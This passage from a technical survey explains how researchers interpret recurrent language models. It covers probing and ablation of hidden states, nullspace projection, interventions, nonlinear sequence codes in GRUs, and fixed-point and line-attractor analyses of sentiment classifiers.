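In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz and colleagues ablated one unit at a time and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the network has to retain the plural number of "keys" past the singular "cabinet". Two units mattered most over such distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Readable units can therefore also be important, so the results from image classifiers don't always hold for recurrent networks.

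For information that is spread over many units, we can remove a direction instead. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is

$$h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$$

Researchers often treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang shows that neither conclusion is safe. He removed one direction from the hidden states and trained new probes on the altered states. He tested five architectures, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three tasks: bracket depth, the parity of a string of bits, and a task in which the order of the symbols matters. With four training runs for each combination, this gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

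Suppose the state is $(y, y)$, with the same value stored twice, and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if its other parts use the first copy, and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result measures how the network would perform without $y$. Jiang's bracket models lost nearly a third of their accuracy after this kind of removal, although the depth was as readable as before.

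A better test is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. We train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what is left, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. We then delete all these directions while the network runs. Deleting many directions can do damage whatever they contain, so Jiang also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy when he removed the probe directions, and less than 3% when he removed random ones. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo similarly removed a subspace to test their account of modifier words.

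The random comparison can't rule out that the directions carrying bracket depth also carry something else the network needs, since a random direction is less likely to do so. The method also can't remove information that no linear probe can detect, which Jiang acknowledges as an open problem.

Rescaling units before training a probe can distort the results in a way that is easy to miss. Researchers often rescale each unit to have the same variance, then convert the probe's direction back by dividing each entry by that unit's standard deviation, which gives very large weights to units that barely vary. In one of Jiang's pretrained Mamba models, the probe's direction captured no more of the state's variation than a random direction did. Removing it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the full set of directions cost the model almost all its accuracy, so the small drop didn't show that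 the information was irrelevant.

### Necessary and sufficient

Removing part of the hidden state tests whether it is necessary for an effect, and setting it to a chosen value tests whether it is sufficient. In the toy network, the marker $n$ is both necessary and sufficient for flipping the score of "bad". Setting $n$ to 0 after "not" changes the output for "not bad" from +1 to −1, and setting it to 1 after "the" changes the output for "the bad" from −1 to +1.

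The two tests come apart as soon as the network stores the marker twice. Suppose the next word reverses its sign according to either the larger of the two copies or their product:

| How the network combines the copies | One copy set to 0 after "not" | One copy set to 1 after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Larger value | "bad" still reversed | "bad" reversed |
| Product | "bad" no longer reversed | "bad" not reversed |

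Taking the larger value makes each copy sufficient but not necessary, while taking the product makes each necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who runs only one test on one copy could therefore conclude that the copy does everything or nothing.

The generation experiment by Radford and colleagues is a test of sufficiency, since fixing the sentiment unit was enough to steer the text. So is an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues from 2018, in *Under the Hood*. They trained probes to predict the number of the subject from the states of an LSTM language model. While the model processed difficult sentences, they moved its state in the direction that made the probe more confident of the correct number:

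$$h' = h - \eta\, \nabla_h L$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the step size. For the linear probe above, the gradient is $(\hat p - y)\,u$, where $y$ is the correct answer, so the state moves along the probe's direction and moves further when the probe is more wrong. The language model then made fewer agreement errors. This is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone, because an unused direction would not have affected the verb, but it doesn't show that the model normally depends on that direction. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a subspace had the expected effect on the output, but through a parallel pathway that is otherwise dormant.

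Swapping states between two inputs can test for more specific effects, but swapping the whole state of a recurrent network is uninformative. The state (for an LSTM, both of its vectors) is all that the network carries forward, so after the swap any recurrent network, however it works, will continue as if it had processed the text that the state came from.

We need to swap only the part of the hidden state that an explanation identifies. After "good not", the toy network has $m = 0.9$ and $n = 1$. After "bad the", it has $m = -0.9$ and $n = 0$. If the next word in both texts is "bad", the outputs are normally 1.81 and −1.81. If we copy only $n$ from the first text into the second, the second output becomes $-0.81 + 1 = 0.19$. Neither text gives this value on its own, so a correct prediction of 0.19 is good evidence that $n$ stores the negation separately from the score.

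### States the network never reaches

All of these interventions can push a network into a state that no text would produce. For example, if we set the toy marker $n$ to 5, "bad" adds 9 to the score. We learn nothing from this about how the network processes reviews, where $n$ is always 0 or 1.

Setting a unit to zero can be just as artificial. If a unit stays between 0.7 and 0.9 on every real text, zero is far outside its normal range, and later updates may behave in ways they never do on real text. The resulting damage would make the unit look important even if its small variations had no effect on the predictions. Fixing the unit at its average is safer but doesn't solve the problem, because a combination of values can be impossible even if each value is normal. In the state $(y, y)$, for example, the two copies always agree, so changing one creates a mismatch that the network never encountered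 in training.

Recurrence makes this worse because the altered state is the input to the next update. An unusual state may return to normal within a few tokens or disturb every later one. Intervening at a single token must also be interpreted differently from intervening at every token. After a single removal, the network can rebuild the information from a second copy. Repeated removal prevents this but keeps the network in an unusual state for longer.

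Controls help estimate how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the state. Jiang also removed random directions along which the states vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction, and accuracy barely fell. For swaps, we can choose pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, such as "not" in place of "the", so that the mixed state stays close to real ones. We can also check how far an altered state is from its nearest neighbours among the states of real texts. If it is much further away than real states usually are from each other, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret.

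### A code that linear tools miss

Linear probes, the removal of directions and most swapping methods are based on the assumption that the network stores each piece of information along its own direction or in its own subspace. The strong version of this claim, that networks store everything this way, is false for at least some GRUs. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, the network received its own previous output as the next input. GRUs of all sizes from 48 to 1,024 units learned the task, repeating between 95% and 100% of sequences correctly.

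They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To find these subspaces, they trained a rotation of the final state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, keeping the GRU's weights fixed. They then copied the dimensions for some positions from one sequence into another. If the subspaces are right, the network should output the second sequence with exactly the symbols at those positions replaced. Where this failed, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, which would let the network look up the symbol it has just produced and output the one that follows.

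The small networks failed both tests. Csordás and colleagues then plotted the update gates. In a GRU with 64 units, the gates closed gradually and all together over the sequence, while in a large GRU, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions. The pattern in the small GRU suggested that small networks store every symbol in the same directions, each at a smaller magnitude than the last.

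A simplified version that they built shows how this works. Give each symbol a fixed vector $e$, and multiply the size by 0.4 at each position. The sequence "b a c" becomes

$$h = e_b + 0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_c$$

The largest part is "b", so the network outputs "b". It receives this symbol back as input and subtracts $e_b$, which leaves "a" as the largest part. The network repeats these steps until the state is empty. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that the later symbols can't outweigh the first, even if they are all the same. With a factor of 0.4, for example, they add up to $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots$, which is less than 1. Csordás and colleagues compare this code to the layers of an onion.

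A linear probe can find the first symbol, since it has the largest coefficient. It can't reliably find the second. If the probe treats all symbols alike, its score for a symbol either rises or falls steadily with that symbol's coefficient, so it can pick out the largest or the smallest but not the one in the middle. To replace a symbol, we have to know which symbol is there and subtract it at the right size. Changing "a" to "d" in the example means adding $0.4\,(e_d - e_a)$. Csordás and colleagues trained an intervention of this form, with the sizes learned from data. These are the accuracies for each network size, in percent:

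| Units | Linear probe | Swap by position | Swap by pair | Replace at learned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 31 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 89 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 97 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

With 64 units, a researcher who relied on linear probes would conclude that the state doesn't contain the sequence, even though the network repeats 97% of sequences correctly from that state. With 256 units, a linear probe decodes 89% of sequences but doesn't identify the variables the network uses. Swapping the subspaces for single positions works only 18% of the time, because this network stores pairs.

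The last column also needs some caution, because the replacement works on the large networks too, even though they do have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think that its adjustable sizes can imitate the sharper gates of those networks. Two different descriptions of the same network can therefore both pass an intervention test. The evidence is stronger for the small networks because the linear alternatives failed. The swapping method doesn't by itself explain that failure, since it succeeded on GRUs of the same size trained without feedback from their own output. With 64 units, swapping pairs in those networks worked 95% of the time.

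The network needs feedback to remove each layer of the onion code. A text classifier gets no such feedback, so it probably doesn't use this code. Csordás and colleagues don't know whether the code is useful in more realistic tasks. A classifier's final score must lie along a direction in the hidden state because the readout is linear. But a pending "not", or anything else that only affects how later words count, doesn't have to lie along a direction, since the gates and the tanh in later updates can decode it non-linearly.

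Tools that search only for directions can therefore support the claim that information is present, but they can't show that it is absent. This limit also applies to sparse autoencoders, which describe a state as a sum of a few learned directions and which researchers have applied to Mamba. Replacing the linear probe with a more flexible one may not be enough. A probe with a hidden layer read only 4% of the sequences from the 64-unit GRUs, while one designed to read and remove one symbol at a time read 97%. Csordás and colleagues could design that probe only because they had already used a plot of the gates to guess how the GRUs stored the sequences.

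## Fixed points and how the network keeps a running score

Probes and interventions test what a single state contains. They don't explain how a network keeps the effect of "delicious" from the fifth word of a review to the last, because that depends on what every update in between does to the state. One way to study those updates is to set the input to zero and keep applying the update, so that any change in the state comes from the network alone.

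The one-unit network, with a factor of 0.9, loses a tenth of its score at each such step, so it approaches 0 from any starting state. The state 0 is a fixed point because the update leaves it unchanged. With a factor of 1, every state is a fixed point, and the unit holds whatever score it has reached. In a network with hundreds of units, fixed points can form a line through the hidden-state space. This line is a line attractor if the state quickly returns to it after a push to the side but stays at its new position after a push along the line. The network can then store a graded value, such as the sentiment so far, as a position on the line.

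### Fixed points and slow points

The search method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, who used it on networks trained for small artificial tasks. A stable fixed point, or attractor, draws in nearby states, so we can find it by running the network until it settles. A saddle point draws states in along most directions but repels them along a few, so a running network passes near it and moves away again. To find both kinds, Sussillo and Barak search for states at which the network moves slowly. In the form that Maheswaranathan and colleagues later used for sentiment classifiers, the measure of speed for a state of $N$ numbers is

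$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

$q$ is zero only at a fixed point. The search starts from a state the network has visited and follows the gradient of $q$ downhill, adjusting $h$ but never the weights. Each search ends at one point, so researchers repeat it from many starting states.

These points are useful because the update is approximately linear near them. After a small displacement from any state, the network's next movement is the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the displacement, and terms in its square and higher powers. At a fixed point the constant is zero, and for small enough displacements the proportional term outweighs the higher powers. The same is roughly true at a slow point, where $q$ is small but not zero.

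In one of Sussillo and Barak's tasks, a network with 1,000 units had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs, which gives eight possible memories. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the network used a saddle to switch memories, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the network's state passed closer to the saddle and eventually switched to the other memory.

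Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to store two numbers. Its slow points covered a two-dimensional surface. Only two of them were true fixed points, and states that started at the others drifted along the surface during a 1,000-second simulation. A normal trial took about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered for the task. The one-unit network with a factor of 0.999 is similar. Its only true fixed point is 0, but it loses just 0.1% of its score per token, so it behaves almost as if every state were fixed over the length of a review.

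### Searching a sentiment classifier

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first collected the hidden states of an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews as it processed 1,000 test reviews. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions, so training had concentrated them.

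The remaining 10% may still matter. In the toy network with the negation marker, if one token in a hundred is "not", the marker's variance is 0.0099. If the score has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, PCA attributes 99% of the variance to the score, and the marker looks like noise even though it can reverse a prediction.

Next, they started the LSTM from randomly chosen states it had visited during the reviews and ran it without input. The state's speed fell to almost zero within a few steps and was often low from the start, so the network spends most of a review near fixed points. They then minimised $q$ from many such states and kept the points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, which gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture.

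The points lie along a curve when plotted on the principal components, and the curve's main direction, $m$, is aligned with the readout vector. The components came from the states of real reviews but also captured nearly all the variation among the fixed points, which suggests that real states stay close to the curve. Because PCA can make a complicated shape look simple by flattening it, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also applied locally linear embedding, which can follow a curve through many dimensions, to the full states. This gave each point a coordinate between −1 and 1 that matched its position in the PCA plot.

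The number 500 probably depends more on how many searches they ran than on the network, since a line has infinitely many points. The threshold also allows some drift. In a network with 256 units, a state with $q$ just under $10^{-8}$ can move by 0.0016 per token, or 0.28 over 175 tokens if it always moves in the same direction. Whether that is a lot depends on the length of the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds.

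*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) searches for fixed points in PyTorch and TensorFlow networks. The user supplies a trained network, the starting states and the input to hold constant, and the software returns the fixed points with the recurrent Jacobian at each one. It accepts any differentiable function that turns an input and an old state into a new state, so an LSTM works if the user joins its two state vectors into one.

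The software is still usable, but development seems to have stopped. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, lists TensorFlow 2.8 as the newest supported version and warns that package upgrades in 2022 and 2023 broke the test suite. The code was last changed on 30 July 2024, and Ecosyste.ms listed seven open issues in April 2026. Without the tests, running the included example is a sensible way to check a new installation. The example trains a 16-unit LSTM on the three-input memory task and should find an attractor for each of the eight memories.

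Alternatives include renn, a Google Research library for JAX by Maheswaranathan and Ramasesh, and RNNToolkit, which offers similar functions for PyTorch. RNNToolkit's default tolerance for $q$ is $10^{-12}$, much stricter than the value used for the sentiment networks, so the two settings may return different points.

### Linearizing the update

A list of fixed points doesn't tell us what a word does to the state or how long its effect lasts. For that, we replace the update near a fixed point $h^*$ with its linear approximation:

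$$h_t - h^* \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the recurrent Jacobian and $J^{\text{inp}}$ the input Jacobian. Both take different values at different fixed points.

Applying the same matrix over and over is easy to analyse through its eigenvectors. A right eigenvector $r$ is a direction that the matrix only scales, so $J^{\text{rec}} r = \lambda r$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A left eigenvector $\ell$ satisfies $\ell^\top J^{\text{rec}} = \lambda \ell^\top$. Each eigenvalue with its two eigenvectors forms a mode. If the state starts at the fixed point and a word $x$ arrives, the effect of that word $k$ tokens later is the sum over all modes

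$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

The number in brackets is how much of the word enters mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains after $k$ tokens, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it.

The left and right eigenvectors of a mode generally differ. Suppose a network has two units, its readout uses only the first, and its recurrent Jacobian is

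$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

At every step, the second unit passes half its value to the first and keeps the other half. For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is (1, 1). The table follows two words, one that adds 1 to the second unit and one that adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second:

| Immediate effect, $J^{\text{inp}}x$ | One token later | Two tokens later | In the end | Product with $\ell$ |
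|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first word has no immediate effect on the readout but adds 1 to the final score. The second adds 1 to the readout immediately, but its effect then disappears. We need the left eigenvector to predict which words have a lasting effect, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which that effect persists.

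The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies this step, guarantees that a network behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. An ideal line attractor has such an eigenvalue at every point, so the theorem does not cover it. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) acknowledge this in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* and say that it has not seemed to be a major problem in practice.

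### How long a word's effect lasts

An eigenvalue becomes easier to interpret as a number of tokens. If we write the decay $\lambda^t$ as $e^{-t/\tau}$ and solve for $\tau$, we get the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

After $\tau$ tokens, about 37% of an effect remains.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in tokens | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
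| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | 0.000001% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 84% |

Yelp reviews average about 175 words according to Maheswaranathan and colleagues, and 143 in the version of the dataset that Aitken and colleagues used. In the LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, the slowest mode has a time constant of around 1,000 tokens and the next two around 100, while the others decay faster. By the end of an average review, the first word therefore keeps most of its effect in the slowest mode, a little in the next two and practically none in the rest. This is also why the network's states occupy so few dimensions.

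Time constants exaggerate differences between eigenvalues close to 1. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the time constant from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the share of an effect that remains after a 175-token review rises only from 84% to 98%. The formula also gives about 1,000 tokens for an eigenvalue of 1.001, although the effect then grows by 19% over the review instead of shrinking. The eigenvalues are therefore worth reporting along with the time constants.

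### What words do to the state

To connect the slowest mode with sentiment, Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier. They then computed each word's immediate effect, $J^{\text{inp}}x$, at each fixed point. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it.

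They then multiplied each effect by the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, which gives the part of the word's effect that the network will retain. All along the line, positive and negative words had, on average, clearly different values with opposite signs, and neutral words were close to zero. The right eigenvector aligned with the line far more closely than random directions did.

Together, these results describe how a word affects the prediction. "Delicious" pushes the state in a direction that the slowest mode responds to, which moves the state along the line. The shift persists because the mode's eigenvalue is close to 1. After the last word, the readout measures the state's position on the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network is mainly counting positive and negative words.

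The selection of words limits the test. All 300 came from a bag-of-words classifier, so a counting model treats them as clearly positive, clearly negative or irrelevant. A network that counts and also does something else would pass. The evidence is also geometric, showing how eigenvectors, fixed points and the readout line up. Sussillo and Barak went further with their memory network by changing the strength of a pulse and following the state past the saddle. A similar test for sentiment would push the state along the line partway through a real review, then check whether the final logit changes by the predicted amount.

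### Other networks and other tasks

The LSTM on Yelp is one of twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, nearly all of which have a line attractor with the same arrangement of eigenvectors. The exception is the plain network on Yelp, whose states oscillate. Oscillation corresponds to a pair of complex eigenvalues, which rotate the state as well as scaling it. This network is still almost as accurate as the bag-of-words model, so a network can evidently count words without a line attractor, though the paper doesn't explain how.

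Fixed points may help explain a network's behavior even when its state stays away from them. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves of 51 different frequencies and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. The state never came near these points, but the eigenvalues of their two unstable directions matched the frequency of the output.

All the reviewers found the 2019 paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues illuminating, according to the conference's summary (NeurIPS, 2019). One reviewer nevertheless pointed out that points along the line differ in how fast they drift, in their time constants and in their approximation errors. The reviewer suggested using this variation as a test, for example by checking whether evidence accumulates faster where the drift is larger. The reviewer also noticed that, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the LSTM and the plain network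 seem to rank one way by accuracy and the other way by how well they separate positive from negative words. If accuracy depended only on that separation, the two rankings should agree.

Direct replications on sentiment are scarce. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo again found a line attractor, this time in a GRU trained on an artificial sentiment task, but they belong to the same group. Each slow point they show has one eigenvalue very close to 1. Other researchers have found line attractors outside text classification. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes a separate line for each question in networks that answer questions about cause and effect. The left eigenvectors again determine which inputs move the state. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* reviews networks trained to add up evidence and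 reports much the same dynamics across architectures.

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) ran the closest independent study of text, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*. They searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 states of small networks that sort requests into seven types. A GRU with 16 units had three attractors and four saddle points, and no continuous line or surface. This differs from the sentiment result but doesn't contradict it, because seven labels call for a different geometry from two. It shows that the search can return isolated points.

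Their threshold is also stricter than the one used on sentiment. Both require $q < 10^{-8}$, but theirs multiplies the squared distance by ½ instead of $1/N$, which limits the movement per token to 0.00014. For 256 units, the sentiment version allows about eleven times as much. Sussillo and Barak's averaging network contained two true fixed points on a surface of slow points, so the threshold can determine whether we see a few points or a continuum. Studies that compare the two cases should use the same definition.

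### Errors that add up

If the linear approximation describes the network well, we should be able to run it in place of the network. The error of about 10% per step comes from a less demanding test. At every token, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from the LSTM's true state, applied both the real update and the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, and divided the difference between the two results by the length of the new state.

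An error of this size may or may not matter. Suppose a positive word raises the true score from 10 to 11, but the approximation gives 9.9. The error is 10%, yet the approximate score falls when it should rise. If the error is instead in directions that the readout ignores and later updates erase, it does no harm. A percentage of the whole state can't distinguish these cases, so it would be more useful to report the error along the line as a share of the movement each word causes.

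A line attractor also makes it hard to stop the linear approximation's errors from building up over a whole review and spoiling its predictions. If the approximation is off by a constant amount $e$ in the same direction at every token, the total error in a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 never exceeds $10e$, because old errors decay almost as fast as new ones arrive. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, errors decay so slowly that the total reaches about $161e$ after 175 tokens. The same slow decay that lets the network remember "delicious" therefore also preserves the approximation's errors. Errors in random directions would build up less because they would partly cancel.

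A linear model trained directly on the labels was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues think the problem is the approximation and not a lack of expressive power in linear models. That seems right, but the directly trained model shows only that a linear running score is good enough for most reviews. The claim that the LSTM itself keeps such a score still rests on the geometry and on single steps. The analysis predicts which way a word will move the state, but it can't yet reproduce the network's logits.

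### Inputs that change at every token

The whole analysis holds the input at zero, which never happens in a real review. Fixed points depend on the input. If the one-unit network receives "good" at every step, its fixed point moves from 0 to 10, since $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.9, the network has no fixed point on that input, because the score rises by 1 at every step. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) therefore treats each input as defining its own update, and a sequence of inputs as a sequence of updates. A classifier with a vocabulary of 32,768 words has 32,768 updates and switches between them at almost every token.

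Sussillo and Barak chose the input for their fixed-point search to suit each task. For the memory network, which received brief pulses separated by pauses, they set the input to zero. For the network that generated sine waves, they included the constant input that set the frequency, because the fixed points did not exist without it. They left changing inputs for future work. A review has no pauses and its words keep changing, so neither choice fits it perfectly.

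A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether zero was a more natural choice than the average of all words or of all neutral words. The published paper reports that the average embedding lies within 0.008 of the zero vector and gives the same results. This justifies using zero as the centre of the vocabulary, but the linear approximation treats each word as a small change from that centre, and individual words can be far from it. *FixedPointFinder* can search for fixed points with any word as the input, which would show how far the line shifts for "delicious" or "the".

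Linearizing at zero input can also remove part of the computation. Take the toy network with the negation marker again and set its decay factor to 1. Without input, the score $m$ stays where it is and the marker $n$ is 0, so the fixed points form a perfect line. The marker acts only through the product $-2n_{t-1}\,v(x_t)$. Both factors are zero at every fixed point, so the product disappears from the linear approximation, which leaves

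$$m_t = m_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$

This is a bag-of-words model, so it gives "not bad" a score of −1, while the toy network gives +1. Choosing another fixed point doesn't help, because $n$ is 0 at all of them. A researcher could find the line, confirm that its eigenvalue is exactly 1 and correctly describe how single words move the score, without noticing that the network handles negation. The reviewer who listed the variation along the line also asked what happens in the LSTM on "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and speculate that an unknown mechanism explains why gated networks beat the bag-of-words model on Yelp.

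Newer methods try to account for the input. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) defines a threshold for how strongly the input must push the state to switch it from one stable fixed point to another. This suits a network that stores separate memories, but an ideal line attractor has no such threshold because any push moves the state a little.

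Smith and colleagues address two practical problems, choosing the right fixed point and the build-up of errors. They train a second, small network $E$ together with the recurrent one. At each token it receives the current state $a_{t-1}$ of a linear system and returns the point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$ around which to linearize:

$$a_t - e_t = J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,x_t$$

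The training loss has four parts. Two are the task errors of the recurrent network and of the linear system. The third penalises points $e_t$ that are not fixed points of the recurrent network, and the fourth penalises any difference between the two systems' states. After training, the linear system can run through a whole sequence by itself. On the three-input memory task, with a GRU of 100 units, its errors over entire sequences were much smaller than those of the standard method, even when the standard method restarted from the true state at every step.

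Part of this improvement comes from changing the network. On the memory task, the joint training produced different fixed points from those of an ordinary GRU, even when it started from the ordinary GRU's trained weights. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained network and may not fit the original, as with the attention networks that Mohankumar and colleagues trained for diversity. The change was not dramatic on the other two problems tested, which were modeling recordings from a monkey's brain and adding up one of two noisy signals.

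Smith and colleagues did not test their method on text, and negation would be a hard case. In their system, a word's effect depends on $e_t$, and therefore on the network's state when the word arrives, as "not bad" requires. But $e_t$ has to stay close to a fixed point at zero input, and the toy network's marker creates no such point because it vanishes after one token. The method could represent negation only if the trained network had slow points for the state after "not" that differ from the points on the main line.

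## How negation, emphasis and word position are handled

Linearizing the update at a fixed point misses the toy network's negation marker, which is zero there. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo avoid this problem by linearizing at a different state, the one the network is in just after a word such as "not". They keep this state, $h^{\text{mod}}$, as it is and approximate only the response to the next word:

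$$h_t \approx F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) + J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}})\,x_t$$

In the toy network, a word with value $v$ moves the score by $(1 - 2n)\,v$. The input Jacobian is therefore 1 at every fixed point and −1 right after "not", where the approximation correctly predicts that "bad" raises the score. To explain how a trained network uses context, we have to find the words that change its input Jacobian and measure how large each change is and how long it lasts.

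### An artificial language

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first tried this on a language whose rules they knew. It had five valence words with values from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. They trained a GRU on random 50-word reviews to output the running total.

Valence words moved the GRU's state along its line attractor. Modifiers pushed it off the line, and the displacement lasted one token after "extremely" and four after "not". At these displaced states, the linear approximation predicted on average 92% of a word's actual effect on the readout.

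The fixed points still helped explain how long a modifier lasts. In the recurrent Jacobian at nearby fixed points, one very fast mode matched "extremely" and an oscillating pair matched "not". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state that enters these modes, the modifiers no longer affected "bad". So the linear approximation at a fixed point can describe how the network stores a modifier, and misses only the modifier's effect on later words.

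Training was easier than in real sentiment classification because the GRU received the correct total after every word, whereas a real review has only one label for the whole text. The experiment therefore shows that a GRU can handle modifiers this way, but not that it will learn to do so from reviews.

### Modifier words in real reviews

For the GRU they had trained on Yelp, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had no list of modifiers, so they searched for them. They started the network at a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, gave it one of the 10,000 most common words and calculated how much its input Jacobian changed:

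$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*), \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$$

They measured the size of this change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A few words had much larger values than the rest, and they counted every word above 0.1 as a modifier. They call the threshold arbitrary but report that the results hardly depend on it.

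The search found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Zero" and "two" make sense in a review that mentions "two stars". "Worst" carries sentiment on its own, and the method allows a word to be both a valence word and a modifier. The norm also counts changes in directions that never affect the readout, so a word can pass the threshold without changing any prediction.

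A second measure, the barcode, includes only what reaches the readout. For a probe word $x$ it is

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w^\top \Delta J^{\text{inp}}\, x$$

A modifier's barcode gives, for each probe word, the change the word causes in the logit after the modifier minus the change it normally causes. In the toy network, the barcode of "not" is −2 for "good" and +2 for "bad", and the barcode of "the" is 0 for both. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used 200 probe words, the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative in a bag-of-words classifier. In the GRU, the barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" did the opposite, especially to negative words.

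A barcode records a change, so it doesn't show by itself which label a phrase gets. If "bad" normally contributes −1 and the barcode of "not" for "bad" is +0.5, "bad" still contributes −0.5 in "not bad". The LSTM that Arras and colleagues tested classified most negated negative words as negative, perhaps because negation weakened these words without reversing them.

### Two directions and a few tokens

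Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then applied PCA to the states that follow all the modifier words, keeping the components perpendicular to the line attractor. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance. Negators lay on one side of the plane formed by these components and intensifiers on the other, so the GRU handles both with the same few directions. These directions do not appear in the top two components of the network's states on ordinary reviews, so a researcher who plotted only those two would miss them, as with the toy marker that holds 1% of the variance.

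After a modifier followed by empty padding tokens, the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 tokens. The mean time constants were 2.6 tokens for the first component and 4.3 for the second. Three tokens after the modifier, 32% of the displacement remains in the first component and 50% in the second. After ten tokens, 2% and 10% remain. The paper first says that modifiers act for "tens of tokens", but its later phrase, "a few words", fits these numbers much better.

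This decay fixes the toy network's failure on "not very good", because the marker is still present when "good" arrives and later fades without a reset. But it also makes the reach of "not" depend on the number of tokens rather than on grammar. In "We did not stay long. Great food", the "not" in the first sentence could weaken "Great". The GRU may have learned to clear the marker at a full stop, but the test with padding can't show whether it did.

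The two components have similar barcodes overall but differ for some words. "Stars" responds strongly to the first and hardly at all to the second. "Zero" and "five" shift the state only along the first component, so their effect on "stars" is strong but brief.

All this fits into one formula, the bilinear model:

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^\top m^p\big)\, A^p$$

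The number in brackets measures how far the modifier has displaced the state along a direction $m^p$. The fixed matrix $A^p$ determines how that displacement changes the response to each word. As the state returns to the line, the number shrinks and the effect disappears. The toy network needs only one term, with $n$ as the displacement and −2 as the matrix.

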